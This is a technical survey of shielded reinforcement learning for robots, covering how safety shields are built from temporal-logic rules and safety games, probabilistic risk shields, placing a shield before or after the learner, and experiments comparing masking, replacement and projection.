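# Shielded reinforcement learning on physical robots and in robot simulation

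## What a shield is and how it is computed

Shielded reinforcement learning trains and runs a controller, such as a robot's, so that it follows a stated safety rule even while learning. A learning program proposes the robot's next action. A second, much simpler program, the shield, allows the action if it is safe under a model of the robot and its surroundings, and otherwise blocks or replaces it. The classic shield does not learn. Engineers compute it beforehand from the rule and the model, using a provably correct procedure.

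Shields come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Roderick Bloem and co-workers proposed them in 2015 for reactive systems, hardware or software that responds to a continuing stream of inputs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied them to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), and later work builds on their construction.

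### Learning by trial and error, and rules about time

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to act. At each step it observes a state, such as a robot's position and speed, chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones usually counting for less. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. The decision step is the time between two choices that the shield checks. On a robot, it is often much longer than the cycle of the underlying motor controller.

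An agent that learns by trial and error will also try harmful actions. Engineers can penalize collisions, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this does not guarantee safety during or after learning. A shield needs the safety rule in a form that a machine can check, usually linear temporal logic. This logic adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not": G for "always", X for "at the next step", F for "eventually" and U for "until". For example, "never touch the wall" is written as G ¬wall.

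Shields enforce safety rules in a narrow sense, meaning rules whose violations can always be identified after finitely many steps and cannot be repaired by anything that happens later. "Never touch the wall" is such a rule, but "eventually reach the charger" is not, because no finite amount of driving can prove that the robot will never get there.

Some safety rules apply to a sequence of steps rather than a single moment. For example, the rule "never stay on a marked cell for more than two consecutive steps" can be written as G ¬(m ∧ X m ∧ X X m), where m means "the robot is on a marked cell". The robot's current position is not enough to check this rule, because the robot may be on a marked cell for two consecutive steps but not for a third. Checking the rule therefore requires a memory of whether the robot was on a marked cell in the previous steps.

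### From the rule to the shield

Alshiekh and colleagues first turn the rule into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that updates at each step and enters an error state when the rule is broken. The rule for marked cells needs four states: three for counts of zero, one or two consecutive steps on a marked cell, and the error state. A step on a marked cell raises the count by one, and any other step resets it to zero. Long-established algorithms translate safety rules from temporal logic into such automata, so the engineer only has to write the formula.

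The automaton describes what must not happen. The abstraction is a simplified finite model meant to include everything the real robot and its surroundings can do that matters for safety. It contains no probabilities and may leave out whatever is irrelevant to the rule. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a learner controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. The abstraction specifies that between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open and at most 1 litre a second flows out. It leaves out how much energy the heater uses at each water level, which the agent has to learn, because the safety rule does not depend on it.

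An abstraction must keep all the information that determines whether the robot can still be kept safe. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, give the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked but lethal at high speed. A model that holds only the current position cannot distinguish these cases, so the state must include either the speed or enough past positions to calculate it. They prove that for limits on the k-th derivative of position (speed is the first, acceleration the second), a shield needs at most the last k states, and that some cases require all k.

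The safety automaton and the abstraction together form a safety game, a two-player game in which the robot (the agent) tries to avoid unsafe states whatever its environment does. Each game state combines a state of the automaton with a state of the abstraction. The environment picks the next observation from those the abstraction permits, and the agent picks the action. The agent wins if the game never reaches the error state. Because the environment may pick any permitted observation, the game treats unlikely events the same as common ones.

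The algorithm solves the game by working backwards from the set of unsafe states. It adds every state from which the environment can respond to any action by the agent with a move into the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the robot can stay safe forever under the model. Könighofer and colleagues note that the running time grows only linearly with the size of the game graph.

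In each state of the winning region, the shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep the game in that region. At least one such action always exists, because the backward computation removed every state without one. For the water tank, the game has 602 states, and the shield blocks opening the valve once the level is above 93 litres. It does so because the rule also requires the valve to keep each setting for three seconds, and 6 litres can flow in during that time. The same solved game can be used for two types of shield: a pre-emptive shield gives the learner the list of safe actions before it chooses, and a post-posed shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

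### A robot in a corridor

A small example shows the procedure. A robot drives along a corridor of numbered cells towards a wall at cell 6, which it must never reach. Its speed is 0, 1 or 2 cells per step, and it cannot reverse. Each action changes the speed by −1 (brake), 0 (hold) or +1 (accelerate), within those limits, and the robot then moves for one step at the new speed. The notation (3, 1) means "in cell 3 with speed 1".

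The unsafe states are those at or beyond the wall. In the first backward round the algorithm looks for states in which every action leads there, and it finds one: (5, 2). Braking brings the speed down to 1, and the robot still moves one cell, into the wall. Holding takes it further. Nothing has happened yet in (5, 2), but the robot is already lost. In the second round the algorithm looks for states from which every action leads either to the wall or to (5, 2). There are none, since from (4, 2) the robot can brake into (5, 1), and from there it can brake again and stop. The winning region is therefore every state short of the wall except (5, 2), and the shield allows these actions:

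| Cell | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold, accelerate | brake, hold |
| 3 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold | brake |
| 4 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold | brake |
| 5 | hold | brake | none (lost) |

The entry for cell 3 at speed 1 shows why checking only the next position is not enough. Accelerating there takes the robot to cell 5, which is free, so such a check would allow it. But the robot would arrive at speed 2, and no action is safe in state (5, 2). The shield must therefore forbid accelerating in (3, 1).

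The rule about marked cells requires a longer lookahead. Suppose cell 5 is marked. A robot that enters it can neither reverse nor go forward, so it will break the two-step rule by standing still. The first backward round now also removes the states in cell 5 with a count of two, and the second removes those with a count of one. The third removes (4, 2), from which the only alternative to crashing is to brake into cell 5. The shield therefore forbids accelerating at (2, 1), a move that leads to (4, 2) but is not followed by a violation until three steps later. This restriction follows from the formula and the model, so no one had to foresee the chain of events.

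### What is guaranteed, and relative to what

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties. The first is safety, meaning that the robot never breaks the rule, whatever the learner proposes and however badly it has learned. This holds because the robot starts in the winning region, every allowed action keeps it there, and the region contains no error state. The guarantee is absolute, unlike the probabilistic ones below.

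The other property is least interference. A shield is maximally permissive if it forbids only actions that leave the winning region or risk leaving it. Such a shield could not be more lenient, because for any action it blocks, one can construct another Markov decision process that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which that action carries some probability of a violation whatever the learner does later. A shield based only on the abstraction cannot rule out that this is the actual process, so it must block the action. How often a shield steps in is a separate, empirical question. It is measured by the override rate, the share of time steps at which the shield changes the learner's action, which depends on the learner as much as on the shield.

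Both properties hold only relative to the model. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, so that a robot at speed 2 sometimes slides one cell further. If the abstraction includes the slide, the environment player can use it, so accelerating at (2, 1) may end in (5, 2) and the shield forbids that move. If the engineer has left the slide out, the shield allows the move, and the robot may hit the wall even though the shield is provably correct for the model. If the model instead includes slides that never occur, the shield forbids harmless moves and reduces performance, but it still counts as maximally permissive.

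The formal definition of the game counts every state in which the environment has done something outside the abstraction as a win for the agent, so the proof does not cover what happens from then on. The proof also does not cover perception. A shield can keep the robot out of states labelled "collision", as Könighofer and colleagues remark, but it cannot make a vision system label an object correctly.

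### Accepting some risk

Absolute safety is often impossible to guarantee. If the brakes can fail, however rarely, the environment player will make them fail every time, so the robot can guarantee safety only by never moving. A probabilistic shield instead keeps the probabilities in the model and accepts a small risk. It forbids an action if the risk of a violation within a set number of steps would exceed a threshold even if the robot acted as safely as possible afterwards.

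"Lowest achievable" means that the robot takes the action and from then on behaves as safely as it can. The computation again runs backwards. Let p(s, h) be the lowest risk from state s with h steps to go. It is 1 if s is unsafe, and 0 if s is safe and no steps remain. Otherwise it is the smallest value, over all actions, of the average of p(s′, h − 1) over the possible next states s′. The risk of an action is this average for that action, and the shield allows the action if its risk is no higher than the threshold. The number of steps is limited because a small risk repeated forever becomes a certainty. Könighofer and colleagues suggest basing the limit on the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

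In one simulation, a drone delivers a package across a grid with buildings, and in each cell the wind has a 5% chance of pushing it off course. With a threshold of zero, the drone learned to fly around a building. With a threshold of 3% or 5%, it took the shorter path between the buildings but stayed slightly farther from the walls than a drone without a shield.

This kind of shield can let an agent exceed the risk limit, as a four-step example in the same article shows. At each step the agent can take action A, which is harmless, or action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 10%. The total risk over the four steps must not exceed 10%, so the agent may use B once. At the first step, the shield allows B because taking B and then only A carries a risk of 10%. The calculation starts again at each later step and gives the same result. An agent that takes B every time therefore passes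 every check, but its total risk is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Each check assumes that the agent will act safely from then on, but the shield does not enforce this.

Könighofer and colleagues accept this and discuss two alternatives. The shield could block B if the agent has used it before, but shields of this sort tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they penalize the agent for past risks even when no failure followed. The shield could also always block B, which works here but leaves the agent with no allowed action in other models. In a robotics paper, "a probabilistic shield with a 5% threshold" therefore does not by itself mean that the robot fails in at most 5% of its runs.

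Several papers from 2026 try to make the limit hold for the whole run. The simplest method is to give every step its own limit and require that these add up to no more than the overall one. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) does this, for instance by dividing the overall limit by the length of the episode. In the four-step example, each step would get 2.5%, and the shield would block B at every step. The total would stay within the overall limit, but the agent would lose the one use of B that the rule permits.

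A less wasteful shield keeps a running total of the risk already taken. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines an "optimistic" shield of this kind. It adds up how much riskier each choice was than the safest one available, weighted by the probability of getting that far, and permits only the safest actions once the total would pass the limit. In the four-step example, the first B uses the full 10%, and a second would bring the total to 19%, so the shield blocks it.

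But a tally can fail when the path branches. Suppose chance sends the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the risk limit is 50%. An agent that would take the fatal action in only one room stays within the limit, but one that would take it in both is certain to fail. When the agent chooses the fatal action in one room, the shield has no way to determine what it would have done in the other. A shield that allows the fatal action in both rooms is unsafe, and one that blocks it in either room interferes with an agent that would have stayed within the limit. From this example, Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield is both safe and maximally permissive. Classic shields can guarantee both because they enforce absolute safety.

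Constructed shields therefore give up some permissiveness. They start by allowing only the safest actions, then add other choices one at a time, taken from logs or from the running agent. After each addition, a check confirms that even the worst policy the shield now allows stays within the risk limit. In a test on a drone-delivery grid of 1,859 states, the limit was 20% and the unshielded agent failed 24% of the time. The classic shield reduced the risk to zero but allowed only 21% of the agent's choices. A common memoryless shield, which allows actions up to a fixed margin riskier than the safest, allowed every choice and left the risk at 24%. The shield constructed from logs allowed 66% of the choices, at a risk of 20%.

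*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) also gives the shield the information it lacks, by attaching to each state a budget for how much risk the agent may still take. With every action, the agent must also declare how it divides this budget among the possible next states. The average of the shares, weighted by probability, may not exceed the budget, and no state may receive less than the lowest risk achievable from it. In the four-step example, the agent starts with a budget of 10%. If it takes B, it has a 10% probability of reaching the bad state, which must receive a share of 100%. This uses up the whole budget, so the agent can take only A afterwards. In the two-room example, the agent must declare beforehand in which room it intends to be reckless. This does not contradict the impossibility proof, which concerns shields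 that have access only to the agent's past and its present choice.

The 2025 version requires exact knowledge of the probabilities that matter for safety. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace these with ranges estimated from samples and plan for the worst case within each range. They prove that every policy the shield allows respects the limit if the true probabilities lie inside the ranges. They also prove that, under further conditions, the shield still allows the best safe policy or one nearly as good. In tests on a video-streaming model, a grid world and a Pac-Man game, these shields kept the agent within the limit, while shields built on single best estimates often let it exceed the limit when there were few samples. With too few samples, however, the ranges were so wide that no robust shield could be built.

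Other recent shields also limit the risk of each action without limiting the risk that accumulates over many actions. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state that their shield ignores accumulated risk to keep the computation tractable. When it finds no action below the threshold, it falls back on those closest to the safest one. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a shield from a fixed set of recorded data and proves that, with high confidence, the risk of each action the shield allows is below the threshold in the true process. This guarantee covers only single actions, so risk can still accumulate over a sequence of them.

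### Other safety filters

Robotics researchers sometimes also use the word "shield" for other methods that check or change a controller's commands before they reach the motors. A control barrier function is a formula over the robot's continuous state that is positive where the robot is safe, and the filter alters each command just enough to keep the value from falling below zero. Reachability filters use equations of motion with bounded disturbances to compute the set of states in which a disturbance can force a failure, and they take over at the edge of that set. The states outside it are the closest continuous counterpart of the winning region. Model predictive shielding doesn't compute such a set in advance, but simulates the proposed action followed by a backup controller at every step, and allows the action only if the backup would bring the robot to safety. Cano and colleagues distinguish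 their automaton-based shields, which come from a finite game solved beforehand, from continuous safety filters, which typically need a continuous model of the dynamics and often solve an optimisation problem while the robot runs. The finite game handles rules with memory, such as the one about marked cells, without special treatment, and it yields the most permissive shield for its abstraction. However, someone has to divide positions, speeds and commands into a finite number of pieces, and the guarantee depends on how well that division represents the robot.

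## Placing the shield before or after the learner

A pre-emptive shield lists the safe actions before the learner chooses, while a post-posed shield corrects unsafe choices afterwards. The two are equally safe when they come from the same solved game, but they produce different training data, and some learning algorithms handle one kind much better than the other.

### One solved game, two connections

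Cano and colleagues define both placements as functions. Let h be the history of states so far, and let ξ(h) be the set of actions that the maximally permissive strategy allows after h. The pre-emptive shield is ξ itself, and the learner may choose only from ξ(h). The post-posed shield takes h and a proposed action a. It returns a if a is in ξ(h), and otherwise it returns the members of ξ(h) as possible substitutes. Cano and colleagues call these the "pre-shield" and "post-shield", but other authors use those names to distinguish whether the shield is active during training or only afterwards.

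The construction by Alshiekh and colleagues is also identical for both placements until the winning region is complete. For a post-posed shield, the engineer must then choose which allowed action replaces a forbidden one in each state, because the robot can execute only one action. A shield with memory must also keep track of what the robot did. A pre-emptive shield needs the learner's choice as an extra input for this, whereas a post-posed shield does not, because it issues the action itself.

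Probabilistic shields can also be placed before or after the learner. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a software library that computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training. The user then sets a risk threshold and wraps the learning environment in either a pre-emptive or a post-posed shield, both built from the same risk values.

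The safety proof requires only that every executed action comes from ξ(h), which is true for both placements. Neither placement rules out a safe policy. A learner behind a post-posed shield can follow any policy that a pre-emptive shield would permit, by proposing only allowed actions.

### What the learner records

The robot in the corridor illustrates the difference. In cell 3 at speed 1, it may brake or hold its speed but not accelerate. Suppose the robot earns one point for each cell it travels, and the post-posed shield always replaces a forbidden action with braking. After each step, the learner records the state, action, reward and next state, and it learns from these records.

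Under a pre-emptive shield, the learner receives the list "brake, hold" and cannot request acceleration. A post-posed shield lets the learner request acceleration but then brakes, and the robot stays in cell 3 at speed 0 and receives no reward. The designer of the learning program must decide which action to record and whether to penalize the forbidden request (here by 5 points).

| Arrangement | Recorded action | Recorded reward | Next state |
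|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive shield, learner picks "hold" | hold | 1 | (4, 1) |
| Post-posed shield, credit to the executed action | brake | 0 | (3, 0) |
| Post-posed shield, credit to the requested action | accelerate | 0 | (3, 0) |
| Post-posed shield, penalty on the requested action | accelerate | −5 | (3, 0) |

Crediting the executed action accurately records what the physical robot did, but omits the action the learner selected. The learner's estimate of the value of accelerating in this state therefore does not change, and if that estimate is the highest, the learner will select the same forbidden action on every visit.

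When the requested action is credited, requesting "accelerate" has the same effect as requesting "brake" in this state. The learner finds that the request brings no reward, and will come to prefer holding if that brings more. But where braking is the best move, it has no reason to request "brake" rather than "accelerate", so the finished policy may contain many forbidden requests. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this provided the shield stays in place after training, because the shield replaces each forbidden request with a safe action.

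The penalty removes the tie. Requesting acceleration now leads to the same outcome as braking, minus 5 points, so requesting braking is always better. The same reasoning applies to every state and every substitute, so the penalty does not change which safe policy is best. A learner may still not have learned this everywhere by the end of training, and Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield active with the penalty too.

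These options can also be combined. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists a variant that stores two records for each corrected step, one for the executed action with its true reward and one for the requested action with the penalty.

Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the executed action, because a shield placed after the learner otherwise disrupts the association between actions and rewards. This advice is sound for some algorithms, but the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues shows that it is bad for others.

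### When learning still converges

Some learning algorithms, such as tabular Q-learning, are proven to find the best policy in any finite Markov decision process, given enough experience. Tabular Q-learning keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. Alshiekh and colleagues show that these proofs still hold when a shield is added. They treat the shield and the environment as a single decision process, whose states are pairs of an environment state and a shield state.

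With a pre-emptive shield, this combined process is the original one with the forbidden actions deleted. With a post-posed shield all actions remain, but the forbidden ones have new consequences. Krasowski and colleagues write these out. If the shield picks substitute b in state s with probability ρ(b | s), then any forbidden request leads from s to s′ with probability

Σ_b ρ(b | s) · T(s, b, s′),

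where T(s, b, s′) is the probability that action b leads from s to s′. Its expected reward is the average of the substitutes' rewards, weighted in the same way. If the corridor shield chose between braking and holding by a coin toss, "accelerate" in (3, 1) would simply be an action that leads to (3, 0) or (4, 1) with equal probability and earns half a point on average. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges on such processes converges here, and what it finds is the best policy available under the shield.

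The argument requires a fixed substitution rule. The probabilities may depend on the environment, the shield's memory and the request, but they must not change over time, so the argument does not cover a shield that engineers update during learning. Pranger and Könighofer mention a post-posed shield that substitutes the safe action with the highest current Q-value. This shield also violates the requirement, though less obviously, because Q-values change throughout training. One can repair the argument by counting the learner's whole ranking of actions as its choice, since the shield then always executes the first safe action in the ranking.

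The learner must also receive the shield's state wherever that state matters. Under the two-step rule for marked cells, if the learner receives only its position, its request to stay will sometimes succeed and sometimes fail for the same input. Adding the step counter to the input removes this ambiguity. In the wall-avoidance version of the corridor, cell and speed already determine the shield's state, so the learner needs no extra input. But with complicated rules and abstractions, the shield may have very many states, and including them makes the learning problem larger.

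A finished policy that no longer learns needs none of this. Alshiekh and colleagues say the big advantage of the post-posed shield is that it can be attached to such a policy, which needs no information about the shield. The convergence argument applies only if the learning algorithm already had a convergence guarantee. Algorithms that use neural networks generally lack one, so the effect of the shield's placement on them has to be determined by experiment.

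### What each placement demands of the algorithm

A pre-emptive shield works only with an algorithm that accepts a list of allowed actions, known as a mask. Q-learning needs the mask in three places: when it explores at random, when it picks the action with the highest estimate, and when it updates the table. The last is easy to overlook. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, masked Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards

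r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over the allowed actions a′ only,

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that all entries of the corridor robot's table start at 10, a common trick to encourage exploration. The entry for accelerating in (3, 1) then stays at 10 forever, since the robot never does it. An unmasked update would treat (3, 1) as a state worth 10 points, although the robot can travel at most two more cells from there, and would draw the robot towards it for no reason.

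Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used algorithm that trains a neural network to output a probability for each action. A mask sets the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero and scales up the rest until they sum to one. If the network gives 0.5 to accelerating, 0.3 to holding and 0.2 to braking, and accelerating is forbidden, the mask leaves 0.6 for holding and 0.4 for braking. Standard software libraries contain masked versions of PPO, and both Könighofer and colleagues and Pranger and Könighofer use one in their demonstrations. A pre-emptive shield is hard to integrate with an algorithm that has no masked version.

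Masks are harder to define when the action is a continuous quantity such as a motor torque. Krasowski and colleagues propose compressing the full range of commands onto the safe range. If commands run from −1 to 1 and only those between −0.4 and 0.4 are safe, the command 0.5 becomes 0.2. This changes safe commands too, and it requires both ranges to have the same centre. If everything from −1 to 0.4 is safe, the robot can still use only −0.4 to 0.4 and loses its strongest braking.

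A post-posed shield can run with any learning algorithm, unmodified, but the actions it substitutes can make the training data unsuitable for on-policy algorithms. An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn from actions that another program chose. The record "braked in (3, 1), earned 0, arrived in (3, 0)" is equally informative whether the learner or the shield decided to brake. An on-policy algorithm, such as PPO, must learn from actions that its own current policy selected. It makes actions that turned out well more probable, and this calculation is correct only if each action appears in the data as often as the policy selects it.

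Suppose the policy in (3, 1) accelerates with probability 90% and holds or brakes with probability 5% each, and the shield replaces acceleration with braking. If the records contain the executed action, 95% of them are "brake", which the policy selects 5% of the time, so braking gets 19 times the weight it should. If the records contain the requested action, the frequencies match the policy's probabilities, and the recorded outcome is what the request leads to under the shield.

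Some shields replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. According to Krasowski and colleagues, Sebastien Gros and co-authors argue that if the requested action gets the credit, Q-learning needs no change, but policy-gradient methods such as PPO need the substitution built into the gradient for stable learning. Krasowski and colleagues consider it unclear whether that correction matters in practice or whether a simple penalty is enough.

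### Choosing the replacement

A post-posed shield can substitute any allowed action without affecting the proof of safety, but the choice can greatly affect performance. A fixed substitute such as "stop" or "brake" is the simplest. When finding the set of safe actions takes a lot of computation, a backup controller that supplies one verified action may be the only practical option. Random selection among the safe actions makes the robot try more of them, but it makes less use of what the robot has already learned.

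The shield can also substitute the safe action nearest to the request, which is called projection. This requires a measure of distance between actions, which is usually available for continuous commands but often not for discrete ones. Projection tends to leave the robot at the edge of what is safe. In the corridor, "hold" is nearer to "accelerate" than "brake" is. If the learner keeps requesting acceleration from (3, 1), the shield holds the speed twice and the robot arrives in (5, 1), where braking is the only safe action left. Krasowski and colleagues observed this effect in experiments, where a few unsafe requests in a row quickly shrank the set of safe actions. Jaime Fisac and co-workers had argued in 2019 that the shield should instead choose the action that takes the robot furthest from the unsafe states, since this performs better when the model of a real robot is uncertain.

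Alshiekh and colleagues let the learner submit a ranked list of actions instead of a single one. The shield executes the first safe action on the list and substitutes another action only if none on the list is safe. They tested this with tabular Q-learning in two grid worlds where a robot moved north, south, east or west and had to visit coloured regions in a given order. One grid, of 9 × 9 cells, contained walls and four bombs on which the robot could not stay for more than two consecutive steps. The other, of 15 × 9 cells, contained a second agent circling the centre, and the robot had to avoid hitting it or the walls.

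In the larger grid, the learner that submitted three actions and received no penalties for corrections found the best path. Learners that submitted one action or received penalties settled on worse paths. In the smaller grid, a learner that submitted three actions reached the maximum reward despite penalties, and learned faster than the unshielded versions. A penalty should not change which safe policy is best, so the worse paths in the larger grid are probably due to incomplete learning.

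The advantage of the longer list has two possible causes, which the experiment does not separate. The first is that the robot nearly always executes the safe move the learner ranks highest, much as it would under a pre-emptive shield, because with only four moves available, a list of three leaves the choice to the shield only when the learner's top three are all unsafe. The second is that a longer list lets the learner update more table entries per step, up to four after a correction, compared with two for a single proposal.

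A ranking relies on what the learner already knows, which may be out of date. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, choose the replacement action by simulating ahead. They use Dyna-Q, a version of Q-learning that also learns a model of the environment and practises in it. In their experiments, the robot trains without a shield in one grid world and is then deployed with a shield in a changed one. At each step, the shield checks whether the learned policy stays safe for the next N steps. If it does not, the program copies the Q-values of all states within reach and updates the copy by simulated practice in which the shield corrects every unsafe move. The robot then takes the action that looks best in the updated copy, apart from occasional random moves, and the program discards the copy.

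This gives up the principle of least interference, since the shield may override an action that is still safe. Jin and colleagues do so deliberately, because a shield that waits until the last moment can leave the robot stuck or oscillating at the edge of the safe region. In their first test, new obstacles blocked the path that the robot had learned. A shield that substituted "stop" kept the robot safe but left it standing in front of the obstacles indefinitely. With the predictive shield, the robot went round in a loop at N = 0 but found a way through at N = 1. Over several starting positions, its paths were on average 6% longer than the shortest possible at N = 1 and 5% longer at N = 2. A Dyna-Q agent found the shortest path, but only after additional training in the changed grid.

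In the second test, a gate on the learned path was closed at first and opened at the third time step. The simple shield substituted "stop", so the robot waited and then drove through, which was optimal. The predictive shield with N = 1 was again about 6% over the optimum, while the retrained agent, which had learned a detour, was 35% over. Jin and colleagues point out that if the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, the detour would have been the right choice, and the simple shield would have kept the robot waiting.

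Simulation takes time even in a small world. In the grid with new obstacles, which had at most 49 cells, each step took 1.2 seconds with N = 1 and 1.8 seconds with N = 2. The method is provably optimal only if the model is complete, the horizon covers every reachable state, and nothing in the environment moves. Moving obstacles are especially hard to handle because the prediction must include everywhere they could go. An obstacle that moves one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half the cells in these grids.

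### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Krasowski and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these options. They tested masking, which corresponds to a pre-emptive shield, and two kinds of post-posed correction: replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones, and projection. The tasks were balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilizing a simulated quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each: PPO with discrete actions, PPO with continuous actions, the deep Q-network (DQN, Q-learning with a neural network), and two off-policy algorithms for continuous actions, TD3 and SAC. All methods shared the same set of safe states, which the researchers computed from equations of motion with bounded disturbances rather than from a temporal-logic game.

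No shielded agent violated the safety limits in either task, as the theory predicts, because the simulator drew its disturbances from the same bounded range assumed in the safety check. In the quadrotor task, unshielded agents with continuous actions (PPO, TD3 and SAC) still had violation rates of 94% to 96% after training. Unshielded PPO with discrete actions had a rate of zero and performed as well as its best shielded counterpart.

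The pendulum hardly distinguished the methods. For the quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues conclude that random replacement performed best on average. The mean rewards of the trained agents, with credit to the requested action, show how much this depends on the algorithm (values closer to zero are better):

| Algorithm | Masking | Random replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.43 | −0.39 | −0.31 |
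| PPO, discrete actions | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.34 |
| TD3 | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| DQN | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.09 |

Projection performed best with continuous PPO, and masking performed best with TD3. Several of the gaps are also small compared with the variation between runs. For discrete PPO, the standard deviations were about 0.15. The continuous masking results reflect the compression method with its shared centre, which can withhold many safe commands. With discrete actions the mask is exact, and random replacement performed better in both cases. Krasowski and colleagues suggest testing whether a masked agent learns better if it also receives information about how far the mask has narrowed its choice of actions.

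They also report that replacement relied least on the safety mechanism, but they used the same measure, the override rate, only for replacement and projection. For masking, they compared the size of the safe action set with its size when the quadrotor is at rest in its target position.

The clearest result concerns credit assignment. For random replacement on the quadrotor, the mean rewards were as follows, with override rates in brackets:

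| Algorithm | Credit to requested action | Penalty on requested action | Credit to executed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.43 (86%) |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.42 (82%) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.18 (7%) |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) |

With PPO, which is on-policy, crediting the executed action produced agents whose requests the shield overrode in more than 80% of steps. With the off-policy algorithms TD3 and SAC, the choice made almost no difference. Crediting the executed action also failed on the pendulum when PPO used projection, where the final reward was −1.14 with continuous actions and −0.52 with discrete ones, compared with −0.06 to −0.15 for nearly every other combination. Könighofer and colleagues' advice to reward the executed action therefore suits off-policy learners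 and should not extend to PPO. Krasowski and colleagues recommend penalizing the requested action by default and crediting the executed action only with off-policy algorithms. They warn that in other tasks the size of the penalty may need careful tuning, or the penalty may fail altogether if the agent finds a way to exploit the reward.

A penalty also makes the choice of substitute less important, because a learner that rarely makes forbidden requests rarely receives a substitute. When the requested action received the credit and there was no penalty, discrete PPO scored −0.13 with random replacement and −0.34 with a backup controller. With the penalty, the scores were −0.11 and −0.19. For SAC, the gap between the two kinds of substitute shrank from 0.06 to 0.02. The backup controller sometimes did better, however. Continuous PPO without a penalty scored −0.27 with the backup controller and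 −0.39 with random replacement. Agents also did better with a backup controller in an energy-management study by Glenn Ceusters and co-authors that Krasowski and colleagues review.

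## How shielded training affects exploration and later dependence on the shield

Besides choosing where a shield sits in the learning loop, engineers choose whether to run it during training, deployment or both. If it runs only at deployment, the learner can still cause accidents while it trains, which matters little in a simulator but a great deal on a physical robot. If it runs only during training, the finished policy has to be safe on its own.

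The terms "pre-shielding" and "post-shielding" can refer to the shield's position or to when it is added. Könighofer and colleagues use them for position. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) uses "pre-shield" for a shield that is active from the start of training and "post-shield" for one that engineers add after training. Its finding that pre-shielding performs better is therefore about timing, and does not show that pre-emptive shields are better than post-posed ones.

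### Training under the shield or adding it afterwards

Brorholt and colleagues simulated five systems: a random walk that must reach a finishing line within a time limit, a ball that the controller must keep bouncing, a car that follows another as closely as possible without crashing, a voltage converter and an oil pump. For each, they divided the continuous states into cells and found the possible transitions between cells by simulating from a few points in each cell. Sampling can miss a transition, so these shields are not proven safe. They tested each shield with an agent that acted at random, and found no safety violations when they used enough sample points.

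They then compared three kinds of agent. The first trained without a shield and received a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for each violation. The second trained the same way but was given a shield afterwards. The third trained under the shield. They ran each training setup ten times and excluded the penalties from the final costs. Unshielded agents with low penalties had the lowest costs but broke the safety rule. Higher penalties made violations rarer but did not eliminate them. Among the shielded agents, those that had trained under the shield did better than those given it afterwards.

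The car shows how large the difference can be. For the shield added after training, Brorholt and colleagues also tried several ways of choosing among the safe substitutes:

| Arrangement | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Added after training, random safe substitute | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| Added after training, substitute minimizes interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| Added after training, substitute minimizes cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
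| Added after training, agent's preferred safe action | 11,493 | 14.6 |
| Active during training | 6,912 | – |

This comparison changes timing and placement together, because the shield used in training was pre-emptive and the one added later was post-posed. The row for the agent's preferred safe action nearly separates the two, since a pre-emptive shield attached to the same finished policy would also execute the safe action that the agent ranks highest. The cost in that row stayed above 11,000, so most of the gap is due to timing. An agent that trains without the shield can build its plan around manoeuvres that the shield will later forbid, and substituting a better action does not change that plan.

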